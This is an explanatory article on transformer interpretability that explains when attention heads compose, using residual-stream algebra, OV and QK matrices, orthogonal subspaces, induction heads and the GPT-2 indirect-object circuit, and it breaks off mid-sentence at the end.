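# When attention heads in a transformer do not compose: low-rank weights and orthogonal subspaces

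## How attention heads read from and write to a shared vector

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It treats a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention heads are the parts that carry information from one token's position to another's. A model has many heads, spread over successive layers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI published in 2019 and researchers still use as a test case, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022, *Interpretability in the Wild*). Some of a transformer's abilities depend on heads composing, which means that a head in a later layer uses what a head in an earlier layer produced.

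Some pairs of attention heads do not compose, and one reason is geometric. Heads are connected only through a shared vector, a long list of numbers at each token position. Every head takes its input from this vector and adds its output to it, but uses only a small part of it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), who set out this picture in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, noted that heads can therefore easily write to separate parts of the vector and never interact. If everything an earlier head can add is at right angles to everything a later head responds to, the earlier head's output does not affect the later head.

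### The residual stream

A language model first turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The length of the list is the model's width, written d, and in GPT-2 small d is 768. The starting vector is the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token itself and one for its position in the text. Each layer then computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. The vector at a position, as it stands at any point in this process, is the residual stream. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes it as an exact running sum:

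x_i = emb(t_i) + pos(i) + Σ_c Δ_c(i)

Here t_i is the token at position i, emb and pos are the two starting vectors, and Δ_c(i) is what component c in an earlier layer added at that position. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

Because layers only add to the stream, a head in layer 5 receives the output of a head in layer 1 as a separate term in the sum, unchanged unless some component in between has added its negative. The addition also means that the vector's individual entries have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole 768-dimensional space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. Analysts therefore describe the stream in terms of directions and groups of directions, and rarely in terms of individual entries. A component reads from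 the stream by multiplying the stream vector by a matrix of learned numbers (weights), and writes to the stream by adding a vector to it.

The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) that follows the attention heads in each layer also uses the stream. It takes the vector at each position separately, forms many weighted sums of its entries, passes each sum through a nonlinear function, and adds a combination of the results back to the vector. It therefore never moves information between positions.

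Before the heads or the MLP read the vector, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Analysts can merge everything except the division into the weights that follow, because it amounts to a fixed linear step plus a constant. The division rescales the whole vector by a single number that differs from one vector to the next.

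A single shared vector is still the standard design, but hyper-connections keep several parallel streams at each position, often four. *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that several recent large language models have adopted a simple version, in which each layer still reads one d-long mixture of the streams and writes scaled copies of one output vector back to them. A head's own matrices work as before, but the mixing weights also affect how much of an earlier head's output reaches it. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) cautions that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) found that the signal in these models tends to concentrate in one stream, so the practical difference may be smaller than the design suggests.

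### One head, step by step

Each head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, for queries, keys, values and output. From here on, each is written with d rows and d_head columns, where d_head is the head size. In GPT-2 small, each matrix is 768 by 64. A superscript T marks the transpose, which swaps rows and columns, so W_V^T is 64 by 768 and turns a 768-long vector into a 64-long one. Each of the 64 entries is the dot product of the stream vector with one column of W_V, found by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the products.

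Take a head that is computing its output at position i. It first forms a query from the stream at that position and a key from the stream at every position j up to and including i:

q_i = W_Q^T x_i and k_j = W_K^T x_j

The head takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides it by √d_head (8 in GPT-2 small) to get one score per position. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. These weights, A_ij, are the attention pattern. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), who introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, divided by √d_head because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. They suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where gradients become extremely small.

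The head next computes a value v_j = W_V^T x_j at each position and averages the values, weighted by the attention pattern, to get the result vector r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. The output matrix W_O expands this vector from 64 entries to 768, and the head adds W_O r_i to the stream at position i.

In a small example, d is 4 and d_head is 1. The query is the stream's first entry, the key is its second and the value is its third. The output matrix writes twice the weighted average of the values into the fourth. The stream is (0, 2, 4, 0) at position 1 and (1.1, 1, 2, 0) at position 2. The query at position 2 is 1.1 and the two keys are 2 and 1, so the scores are 2.2 and 1.1, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. The values are 4 and 2, so their weighted average is 3.5, and the head adds (0, 0, 0, 7) to the stream at position 2, which becomes (1.1, 1, 2, 7). A real head does the same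 with queries, keys and values that have 64 entries each, and it reads and writes along directions that rarely line up with single entries of the stream.

Vaswani and colleagues presented the last step differently. They concatenated the result vectors of all heads in a layer and multiplied the long vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to splitting the matrix into one block per head and adding the separate terms W_O r_i. We can therefore describe what a single head writes.

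### Subspaces, orthogonality and rank

A subspace is the set of all vectors formed by scaling and adding a few given vectors. In three dimensions, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) generate every vector of the form (a, b, 0), a plane of dimension 2.

Two vectors are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, when their dot product is zero. For example, (1, 2) and (2, −1) are orthogonal because 2 − 2 = 0. Two subspaces are orthogonal when every vector in one is orthogonal to every vector in the other. The floor of a room and a vertical line are orthogonal in this sense, but the floor and a wall are not, even though they meet at a right angle, because they share the line where they meet.

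The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its outputs. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1 because multiplying it by any vector gives a multiple of (1, 2).

A head's output W_O r_i is a combination of the 64 columns of W_O, so it always lies in the subspace they span, which is the head's write subspace. The columns of W_V span its read subspace for values. A vector orthogonal to all of these columns has a zero dot product with each, so adding it to the stream does not change the head's values, if we ignore the rescaling by layer normalisation. In GPT-2 small, such vectors fill 704 of the 768 dimensions. W_Q and W_K define the read subspaces for queries and keys in the same way. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) describes heads entirely through these four subspaces.

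### The OV and QK matrices

The four matrices act in two pairs. Substituting the formula for the values into the formula for the output gives

output at i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V^T x_j = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V^T) x_j

and writing out the dot product of a query and a key gives

q_i · k_j = x_i^T (W_Q W_K^T) x_j

The products in brackets are the OV matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V^T, and the QK matrix, W_QK = W_Q W_K^T. In the miniature head, W_OV is a 4 by 4 matrix whose only non-zero entry is a 2 in row 4, column 3. W_QK has a single 1 in row 1, column 2.

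| Matrix | Shape | In GPT-2 small | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | d by d_head | 768 by 64 | transposed, turn the stream into queries, keys and values |
| W_O | d by d_head | 768 by 64 | turns the averaged values into a stream vector |
| W_OV | d by d | 768 by 768 | takes a stream vector to the vector the head would write |
| W_QK | d by d | 768 by 768 | takes two stream vectors to one attention score, before division by √d_head |

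Both products, W_QK and W_OV, are 768 × 768 matrices in GPT-2 small, but neither can have rank above 64. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) explain in *Talking Heads* that this is because a head projects the stream down to 64 numbers and then back up to 768. Every output of W_OV is therefore a combination of the 64 columns of W_O, and every output of W_QK is a combination of the 64 columns of W_Q. According to Wang, the rank usually reaches this limit in trained models, though many of the 64 directions may be weak. Because the rank is so far below the width, one head can write to directions that another does not read.

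W_QK determines which positions a head reads from, and W_OV determines what it moves from them. *Tracr* (2023), a paper on compiling programs into transformer weights, notes that softmax is the only nonlinear step in a head. So if we record the attention pattern and hold it fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the stream.

Analysts also prefer the products because the separate factors can change without changing what the head does. Let R be any rotation of the head's internal 64-dimensional space, so that R R^T is the identity matrix. Replacing W_O with W_O R and W_V with W_V R changes the numbers in both factors but not their product: (W_O R)(W_V R)^T = W_O R R^T W_V^T = W_O W_V^T. The individual columns of W_O and W_V therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of rotation, whereas W_OV captures the head's effect on the stream.

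### The strength of each direction

Rank counts directions without regard to how strongly a matrix acts on them. The singular value decomposition (SVD) supplies the missing strengths. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, each with one direction to read, one direction to write and a positive number, the singular value, that scales the result. For the OV matrix of a GPT-2 small head the sum has at most 64 terms:

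W_OV = s_1 u_1 v_1^T + s_2 u_2 v_2^T + … + s_64 u_64 v_64^T

Each term takes the dot product of the stream with the read direction v_k, multiplies it by s_k, and writes that amount along u_k. The read directions are unit vectors orthogonal to one another, and so are the write directions. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0) turns (a, b) into (3b, a). One term reads the second entry and writes it to the first with strength 3, and the other reads the first entry and writes it to the second with strength 1. In the QK matrix, each term instead pairs a direction on the query side with a direction on the key side, and writes nothing.

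The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of a matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This always equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. For the matrix just described, whose singular values are 3 and 1, the norm is √(9 + 1), or about 3.16. The norm is zero only when every entry is zero. Matrices with the same norm can distribute their strength differently across their singular values. For example, a matrix with two singular values of √5 has the same norm as this one.

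### Why formulas differ between sources

This section uses Wang's convention, in which stream vectors are columns and all four head matrices are stored as d by d_head. Other authors use different symbols for the same computation.

| Source | Stream vectors | OV matrix | QK matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | columns | W_O W_V^T | W_Q W_K^T |
| Elhage and colleagues | columns | W_O W_V | W_Q^T W_K |
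| Yamagiwa and colleagues | columns | W_O W_V | W_Q^T W_K |
| Ferrando and colleagues | rows | W_V W_O | W_Q W_K^T |
| *Tracr* | rows | W_V W_O | W_Q W_K^T / √d_head |

The first three rows differ only in whether W_Q, W_K and W_V are already transposed in storage, and their products are identical. With row vectors, the OV matrix becomes the transpose of its column version, so its read and write directions swap. Merullo and colleagues write "OV" but use TransformerLens, a software library that multiplies from the right, so they find a head's write directions where the column convention has its read directions. Both versions of the matrix are 768 by 768, so a program that confuses them will run without an error message. To guard against this, Wang's code compares its OV and QK matrices with those of TransformerLens when it loads a model.

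## What composition between two heads is, and when it is exactly zero

An attention head forms its queries, keys and values from the residual stream, so an earlier head can affect it through any of the three. Elhage and colleagues call these cases Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition, according to whether the earlier head's output changes the later head's queries, keys or values. A pair of heads can compose in any combination of these ways, or in none.

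Q- and K-composition affect which positions the later head attends to, while V-composition affects what information it moves from them. When the later head computes its output at position i, Q-composition depends on what the earlier head wrote at i, and K- and V-composition depend on what the earlier head wrote at each position j that the later head can attend to.

### The four parts of an attention score

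Q- and K-composition both enter through the attention score, which is x_i^T W_QK x_j before division by √d_head. Wang separates them by splitting each stream vector into two parts:

x_i = x̄_i + W_OV,w u_i

The subscript w marks the earlier head (the writer), and r marks the later head (the reader). The vector u_i is the average of the stream vectors that the earlier head attended to from position i, weighted by its attention pattern. W_OV,w u_i is therefore exactly what the earlier head wrote at i, and x̄_i is everything else in the stream. Splitting x_j in the same way and multiplying out gives four terms:

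x_i^T W_QK,r x_j =

x̄_i^T W_QK,r x̄_j

+ x̄_i^T (W_QK,r W_OV,w) u_j

+ x̄_j^T (W_QK,r^T W_OV,w) u_i

+ u_i^T (W_OV,w^T W_QK,r W_OV,w) u_j

The first term does not involve the earlier head. In the second, K-composition, the earlier head's output at j enters through the key. In the third, Q-composition, its output at i enters through the query, so the QK matrix is transposed in that term.

In the fourth term, the earlier head's output enters through both the query and the key. This term contains the K-composition product W_QK,r W_OV,w, and its transpose contains the Q-composition product, so the term is zero if either product is zero. Wang therefore counts two channels through the attention score, not three. In all 9,504 pairs of heads from different layers of GPT-2 small, the fourth product was at most 0.35 times as large as the smaller of the K- and Q-composition products, with each product's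 size measured relative to the sizes of its factors.

The split is exact, but it isolates only the direct effect of one head on another. If the earlier head's output changes the output of an MLP or a third head between the two, that change is part of x̄ and can still reach the later head.

A single pair of heads can rely on its three channels to very different degrees. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, tested a model with two layers, one head in each, and no MLPs. Its task was to read three names, two of them the same, and output the one that appeared once. Adhikari removed one channel at a time by subtracting the first head's output from the input to only the second head's queries, keys or values. In terms of the split, this deletes the third and fourth terms for queries, and the second and fourth for keys.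 Accuracy fell by about 100% without Q-composition, 93% without V-composition and 27% without K-composition.

### V-composition as a virtual head

V-composition does not appear in the attention score. At position i, the later head adds Σ_j A^r_ij W_OV,r x_j to the stream, where A^r is its attention pattern. Part of each x_j is the earlier head's output, W_OV,w Σ_k A^w_jk x_k, in which x_k is the stream as the earlier head read it. Substituting this part gives

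Σ_k (Σ_j A^r_ij A^w_jk) (W_OV,r W_OV,w) x_k

This has the same form as the output of an ordinary head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. The researchers often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, and suggested that virtual heads may already supply whatever is useful from that position.

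### The condition for zero composition

All three kinds of composition depend on a product RW. The writing matrix W is always the earlier head's OV matrix, and the reading matrix R depends on the kind of composition.

| Kind | Reading matrix R | Product RW | What the product affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | W_QK,r^T | W_QK,r^T W_OV,w | attention scores, through the query |
| K-composition | W_QK,r | W_QK,r W_OV,w | attention scores, through the key |
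| V-composition | W_OV,r | W_OV,r W_OV,w | what the later head moves |

If RW is zero, the corresponding term is zero for every possible text. Each entry of RW is the dot product of a row of R with a column of W, so RW is zero exactly when every row of R is orthogonal to every column of W. The rows of R span the read subspace, the directions the later head responds to, and the columns of W span the write subspace, the directions the earlier head can write to. Composition of a given kind is therefore exactly zero when these two subspaces are orthogonal. Wang proves that this is also the only case in which the composition score, the size of RW divided by the sizes of R and W, is zero.

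Writing out the K-composition product in terms of the heads' original matrices shows how much the condition demands:

W_QK,r W_OV,w = W_Q,r (W_K,r^T W_O,w) W_V,w^T

If the columns of W_Q,r are independent, and so are those of W_V,w, the whole product for K-composition is zero only when its middle factor, W_K,r^T W_O,w, is zero. In GPT-2 small this factor is a 64 by 64 matrix containing the dot product of each column of the later head's W_K with each column of the earlier head's W_O, and all 4,096 of these must be zero. The middle factor is W_Q,r^T W_O,w for Q-composition and W_V,r^T W_O,w for V-composition. It can be zero for any one of the three types of composition without being zero for the others.

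*Thoughts on Formalizing Composition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states the same condition in terms of the kernel, the set of vectors that a matrix turns into zero. Composition is zero when the kernel of R contains everything that W can output. The post calls composition complete when the kernel contains none of W's nonzero outputs. For cases in between, it discusses the fraction of W's output dimensions that lie outside the kernel, but describes this measure as too coarse for real models. Learned weights almost never satisfy thousands of equations exactly, so in a trained model the practical question is how close the product is to zero.

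The condition also leaves out the division in layer normalisation. Anything the earlier head adds can change the divisor, which rescales what the later head reads even if the two subspaces are orthogonal.

### Why the reader for keys is W_QK

K-composition concerns the later head's keys, but W_K alone does not determine what the head reads through them, because a key affects the head only through its dot product with a query. If no query has a component along some direction, changing the key in that direction has no effect.

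Suppose that d is 4 and e1 to e4 are the unit vectors along the four entries of the stream. A head has W_K = [e3, e4], so its key consists of the third and fourth entries. Its W_Q is [e1, 0], so the second entry of every query is zero. An earlier head that writes along e4 changes the second entry of the key, but the scores stay the same because that entry is always multiplied by the query's zero. W_QK e4 is therefore zero, while W_K^T e4 is not, so checking W_K alone would wrongly suggest that the earlier head affects the scores.

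This exact failure is unlikely in trained models, because W_Q usually has full rank. In that case, W_K and W_QK have the same read subspace, so composition measured with one is zero exactly when it is zero with the other. The measured strength can still differ. Multiplying W_K by 10 and dividing W_Q by 10 leaves W_QK and every attention score unchanged, but it makes the earlier head's effect on the keys look ten times larger. For the same reason, the reader for V-composition is the later head's W_OV, not W_V alone.

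In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use this dependence on both sides to explain where heads attend. They describe the stream as a sum of features, which are directions they can match to a recognisable meaning, and split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) similarly found that high scores arise when query and key features align in low-rank subspaces.

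Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on its position. Kamath and colleagues point out that, as a result, no single W_QK applies to every pair of positions. The zero condition for keys still holds. If W_K,r^T W_O,w is zero, the earlier head's contribution to the key is zero, and rotation leaves it zero.

### An example with four dimensions

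In this example d is 4 and both heads have a head size of 2. The earlier head has W_V = [e3, e4] and W_O = [e1, e2], so it reads the third and fourth entries of the stream and writes them to the first and second. The later head has

- W_Q = [e1, e4]
- W_K = [e3, e4]
- W_V = [(e2 + e3)/√2, e4]

Before either head acts, the stream is (0, 0, 2, 3) at position 1 and (0, 0, 4, 1) at position 2. At position 2, the earlier head attends equally to both positions. The average is (0, 0, 3, 2), so the head adds (3, 2, 0, 0). At position 1, it can attend only to that position, so it adds (2, 3, 0, 0). The later head then computes its output at position 2.

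The later head's keys do not change, because they consist of the third and fourth entries and the earlier head writes only to the first and second. The query at position 2 changes from (0, 1) to (3, 1). The first entry of the value at position 2 rises by 2/√2, or about 1.41, because the direction (e2 + e3)/√2 lies at 45 degrees to e2.

The four terms of the attention scores from position 2 are:

| Term | Score for position 1 | Score for position 2 |
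|---|---|---|
| Rest of the stream on both sides | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier head through the key (K) | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier head through the query (Q) | 6 | 12 |
| Earlier head through both | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 13 |

Without the earlier head, the scores would be 3 and 1. After division by √2 and softmax, the later head would give position 2 a weight of about 0.20. With the earlier head, the weight is about 0.94. So the earlier head strongly affects where the later head attends, even though K-composition is exactly zero.

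The matrix products give the same result, since W_QK,r W_OV,w is zero, while W_QK,r^T W_OV,w has a 1 in row 3, column 3. Without the transpose, Q-composition would wrongly appear to be zero as well. *Thoughts on Formalizing Composition* proposes measuring composition as a fraction, which here is 0 for keys and one half for both queries and values, as long as the columns of the later head's W_O are independent.

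### Three conditions that are easy to confuse with it

Composition depends on what the earlier head writes and what the later head reads, not on what the later head writes. If the later head in the example has W_O = [e3, e4], the two heads write to orthogonal subspaces, but the earlier head still changes the later head's query by 3. Conversely, if the later head read only e3 and e4 and wrote to e1 and e2, the two write subspaces would be identical and the heads would not compose. Writing to orthogonal subspaces is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the absence of composition, although Adhikari describes the two-layer model, in the hypothetical case where it does not compose, as one whose layers write to orthogonal subspaces.

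**Composition is zero only if the earlier head's write subspace is orthogonal to the later head's read subspace.** Elhage and colleagues describe heads that do not interact as writing to "completely disjoint subspaces". Taken literally, this means subspaces that share only the zero vector, which is too weak a condition even when one of them is the later head's read subspace. For example, two lines that cross at 45 degrees share only one point, but a vector along one has a non-zero dot product with a vector along the other. In the example's values, the later head's read subspace consists of combinations of (e2 + e3)/√2 and e4. The only such combination in the earlier head's write subspace is the zero vector, yet the value still changes by 1.41.

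**Two heads in the same layer.** Heads in the same layer cannot compose, even if one writes exactly the directions that another reads, because they work in parallel and each reads the stream before the others add their output. The product of their matrices may be large, but it does not describe any path through the model. Only heads in different layers can compose, so GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs to consider. Its 12 layers form 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and each pair of layers has 12 × 12 pairs of heads.

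### Induction heads

The best-known example of heads that do compose is the induction head. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, the induction head raises the probability of B. For example, Kamath and colleagues studied the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", where the next token should be "Sally".

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit of two heads:

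1. At each position, a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and copies information about it. At "Sally", this previous-token head adds to the stream that the token before was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head looks for a position whose previous token was "Aunt". It finds "Sally", attends to it and copies it to the output.

K-composition links the two heads. At position j, the previous-token head attends almost entirely to position j − 1, so u_j is close to x_(j−1). The second term of the attention score is then approximately x̄_i^T (W_QK,r W_OV,w) x_(j−1), which compares the current token with the token just before j. For the circuit to work, the product in brackets must give a high score when these two tokens match. If the product were zero, the keys would contain nothing directly from the previous-token head, and the induction head could not use the "Aunt"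 before "Sally" to find "Sally".

Elhage and colleagues tested this account in a two-layer model without MLPs. They expressed the K-composition term in terms of tokens and computed its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that the matrix turns some combination of tokens into a positive multiple of itself, as a matrix that matches like with like should. For the induction heads, the eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive. These heads also kept working on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics cannot help. A later correction to the paper added that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the circuit in that model is somewhat larger than the minimal pair.

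The circuit needs two heads in sequence, so induction heads of this kind do not occur in single-layer models, as Olsson and colleagues note. They are harder to trace through the weights in larger models, where Olsson and colleagues define them by their behaviour on repeated random sequences. Kamath and colleagues nevertheless found the same steps in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some heads turned an "Aunt" feature into a "last token was Aunt" feature at the next token, "Sally". In a similar sentence about "Aunt Mary Sue", the feature for "Mary" on the query side matched a feature for "token after Mary" on the key side. Another interaction, between features for the name of an aunt or uncle on both sides, contributed independently to the match.

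Induction can use Q-composition instead of K-composition. The walkthrough *Induction heads* describes a version in which an earlier head moves information about the position of the first "Aunt" to the second "Aunt", and the later head uses it to form a query for the next position. According to the walkthrough, this version seems to form less easily, because the heads have to move positions between tokens and do arithmetic on them. It also requires position information in the part of the stream that heads can copy. Finding no K-composition between two heads therefore does not rule out that they carry out induction together.

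### The indirect-object circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small uses all three kinds of composition. It completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. The model can do this by finding the names, ruling out the one that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues attributed most of this work to 26 heads in several groups.

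| Earlier head | Later head | Kind | Where the earlier head writes | What the later head gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Induction | K | the token after the first "John" | a way to find that token from the second "John" |
| Duplicate-token or induction | Inhibition | V | the second "John" | the position of the first "John" |
| Inhibition | Name mover | Q | the last token, "to" | a query that avoids "John" |

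Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and record the first one's position. Induction heads provide the same information through a different mechanism. Inhibition heads attend from the last token to the second "John" and copy this information to the last token. There, the information changes the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend to "Mary" more than to "John" and copy "Mary" to the output.

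To find these links, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's contribution to a chosen target, such as the queries of the name movers, with its contribution from a sentence with three unrelated names. They then measured how far the model's preference for the correct name fell. For the name movers' queries, the largest drops came from heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero). Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

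The evidence for V-composition starts with the inhibition heads, which pass on the position of the first "John" but attend mainly to the second. The position must therefore already have been in the stream at the second "John". Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from other sentences. Outputs from sentences with a different position signal reduced the model's preference for the correct name by at least 88% as much as patching the inhibition heads directly. Outputs from sentences with a different name but the same position reduced it by less than 8% as much. So the connections from these heads to the inhibition heads mainly carry position.

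The researchers did not search for heads that affect the name movers' keys at "Mary". Those keys probably contain little about the task, because "Mary" comes early in the sentence and heads writing there can only use the text up to that point, which does not include the second "John". A channel may therefore be of little use for a task even if the read and write subspaces overlap.

In their path patching, Wang and colleagues allowed effects to pass through MLPs between heads, so a large effect does not prove that the direct product RW is large. They also did not check the K-composition of the induction heads in the weights. Merullo and colleagues later used known links as test cases for finding composition in the weights alone. For V-composition they used duplicate-token head 3.0 and inhibition head 7.9, and for Q-composition they used the inhibition heads and name mover 9.9.

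## How low rank gives heads room to miss one another

The heads in these circuits use one another's output, but most pairs of heads in a model belong to no known circuit. Elhage and colleagues argued that heads can easily avoid interacting because each works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The stream does have enough dimensions for this, but if the heads' subspaces were random, they would almost never be orthogonal, so the number of dimensions alone cannot explain why a pair does not compose.

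### Room for orthogonal subspaces

Two subspaces can be orthogonal only if their dimensions add up to no more than the width of the residual stream, which is 768 in GPT-2 small. If heads had full rank, each would read from and write to all 768 dimensions, and every earlier head would compose with every later one. With a head size of 64, an earlier head's write subspace leaves 704 dimensions orthogonal to it. A later head whose read subspace lies within those 704 dimensions reads nothing the earlier head writes.

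The residual stream of GPT-2 small has room for 768/64 = 12 mutually orthogonal subspaces of 64 dimensions each. For example, the first could use entries 1 to 64 of the vector, the second entries 65 to 128, and so on. GPT-2 small also has 12 heads in each layer, because designers often choose the head size so that the dimensions of a layer's heads add up to the dimension of the stream.

Together, the heads in a single layer can therefore write to all 768 dimensions of the residual stream. If they do, a later head can still miss one or several of them, but it cannot miss them all, because every direction it reads has a component that at least one of them can write to.

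### What random placement gives

We can measure the overlap between two 64-dimensional subspaces by taking 64 mutually orthogonal unit vectors in one, projecting each onto the other, and adding up the squared lengths of the projections. The total is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 64 for identical ones, and it does not depend on which 64 vectors we take. This measure is called the projection kernel, and the next section compares it with other scores.

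The average for random subspaces follows from symmetry. In 768 dimensions, a random unit vector has on average 1/768 of its squared length along any given direction, so it has 64/768, or one twelfth, within a given 64-dimensional subspace. For the 64 vectors in an orthonormal basis of a random subspace, the total averages 64²/768, or about 5.33.

Yamagiwa and colleagues offer an analogy with boxes. If we put red balls in 64 of 768 boxes at random, and then blue balls in 64 boxes at random, an average of 5.33 boxes contain both colours. The analogy gives the right average but far too much variation: in about 3 of every 1,000 draws, no box would contain both. The overlap between two random subspaces is instead a sum of 4,096 small squared dot products, whose fluctuations largely cancel. For subspaces of dimension m in a space of dimension d, Yamagiwa and colleagues derive

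mean = m²/d

variance = 2m²(d − m)² / (d²(d − 1)(d + 2))

For GPT-2 small the standard deviation is about 0.108, so an overlap of zero lies 49 standard deviations below the mean. The same formulas give similar results for three other open models:

| Model | Width | Head size | Orthogonal subspaces that fit | Chance overlap | Standard deviation | Distance from chance to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
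| GPT-2 small | 768 | 64 | 12 | 5.33 of 64 | 0.108 | 49 standard deviations |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 896 | 64 | 14 | 4.57 of 64 | 0.094 | 49 |
| BLOOM-560M | 1,024 | 64 | 16 | 4.00 of 64 | 0.083 | 48 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 128 | 32 | 4.00 of 128 | 0.043 | 93 |

A wider residual stream lowers the overlap expected by chance, but the number of standard deviations between that overlap and zero depends almost entirely on the head size. It is roughly the head size divided by √2, so larger heads are even less likely to be orthogonal by accident.

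Chance overlap is weak but not zero. In GPT-2 small, a read subspace at the chance level captures on average 1/12 of the squared length of what the earlier head adds, or about 29% of its length. In Pythia-6.9B, it captures 1/32 of the squared length, or about 18% of the length.

These figures treat all directions in a subspace alike. Wang ran a similar calculation for a trained pair in GPT-2 small, heads 4.7 and 8.10, keeping the strength of each direction and randomising only the subspaces' relative orientation. Perfect orthogonality would be 36 standard deviations below chance, about the same as for two subspaces with 48 equally strong directions. Wang also tested models with random initial weights and found that only 2–3% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance. If two heads in a trained model are nearly orthogonal, training almost certainly made them so.

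### More writers than the stream has room for

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and their write subspaces have 144 × 64 = 9,216 dimensions in total, 12 times the width of the stream. So the subspaces cannot all be orthogonal, and a short calculation gives their minimum average overlap.

Let P_i be the projection matrix onto head i's write subspace. It leaves vectors in the subspace unchanged and maps vectors orthogonal to the subspace to zero. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is 64. The overlap between heads i and j is the trace of P_i P_j. Let S be the sum of all the projection matrices, N the number of heads, and m the head size.

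1. The trace of S is Nm = 9,216. This is also the sum of its 768 eigenvalues.
2. When a sum is fixed, the sum of squares is smallest if all the numbers are equal. The squared eigenvalues of S therefore add up to at least (Nm)²/d = 110,592. Their sum is the squared Frobenius norm of S.
3. Multiplying out the same squared norm gives the overlap of every head with every head, including itself. This equals Nm + N(N − 1) × the average overlap between different heads.
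4. The average overlap is therefore at least ((Nm)²/d − Nm) / (N(N − 1)) = 101,376/20,592, or about 4.92.

The chance level is 5.33, so even the best arrangement lowers the average overlap by only 8%, to 4.92. However, a single pair with that overlap would be nearly four standard deviations below chance, so a difference from chance can be statistically significant even when it is small.

The bound limits the average overlap, but it allows most pairs to be orthogonal. Suppose we divide the stream into 12 blocks of 64 dimensions, and all 12 heads in each layer write to that layer's own block. The 792 pairs of heads in the same layer then overlap completely, and the 9,504 pairs in different layers do not overlap. The average overlap over all pairs is still 4.92.

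Composition depends on the overlap between write and read subspaces, so the bound does not limit it either. If all heads wrote to one half of the stream and read from the other, their write subspaces would lie within the same 384 dimensions and overlap by at least 10.3 on average, yet no pair would compose. Training is unlikely to produce this extreme case, because such a model could not form an induction circuit from two heads.

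A head's read subspace can have below-chance average overlap with the write subspaces of earlier heads only if those heads write to some directions less than to others. Suppose that the 132 heads before the last layer of GPT-2 small have write subspaces that together cover every direction equally. Their projection matrices then add up to 11 times the identity matrix. The total overlap with any 64-dimensional read subspace in the last layer is 11 × 64 = 704, or 5.33 per earlier head, which is exactly the chance level. A last-layer head can then overlap less with some earlier heads only by overlapping more with others.

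MLPs add to the demand for space in the residual stream, which Elhage and colleagues describe as a demand for bandwidth. A neuron is one of the weighted sums an MLP forms, together with the nonlinear function applied to it, and each neuron writes along one direction. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by about 100 to 1.

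The neurons can share the stream through superposition, which stores more directions than there are dimensions by making them nearly orthogonal instead of exactly orthogonal. Superposition can keep individual signals apart more easily than whole heads. In 768 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.036, so a component that reads one direction picks up very little from a neuron that writes along another. A head's read subspace has 64 dimensions, so it captures 64 times as much of the written vector's squared length on average.

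Elhage and colleagues also describe two ways in which the stream may be less crowded than these counts suggest:

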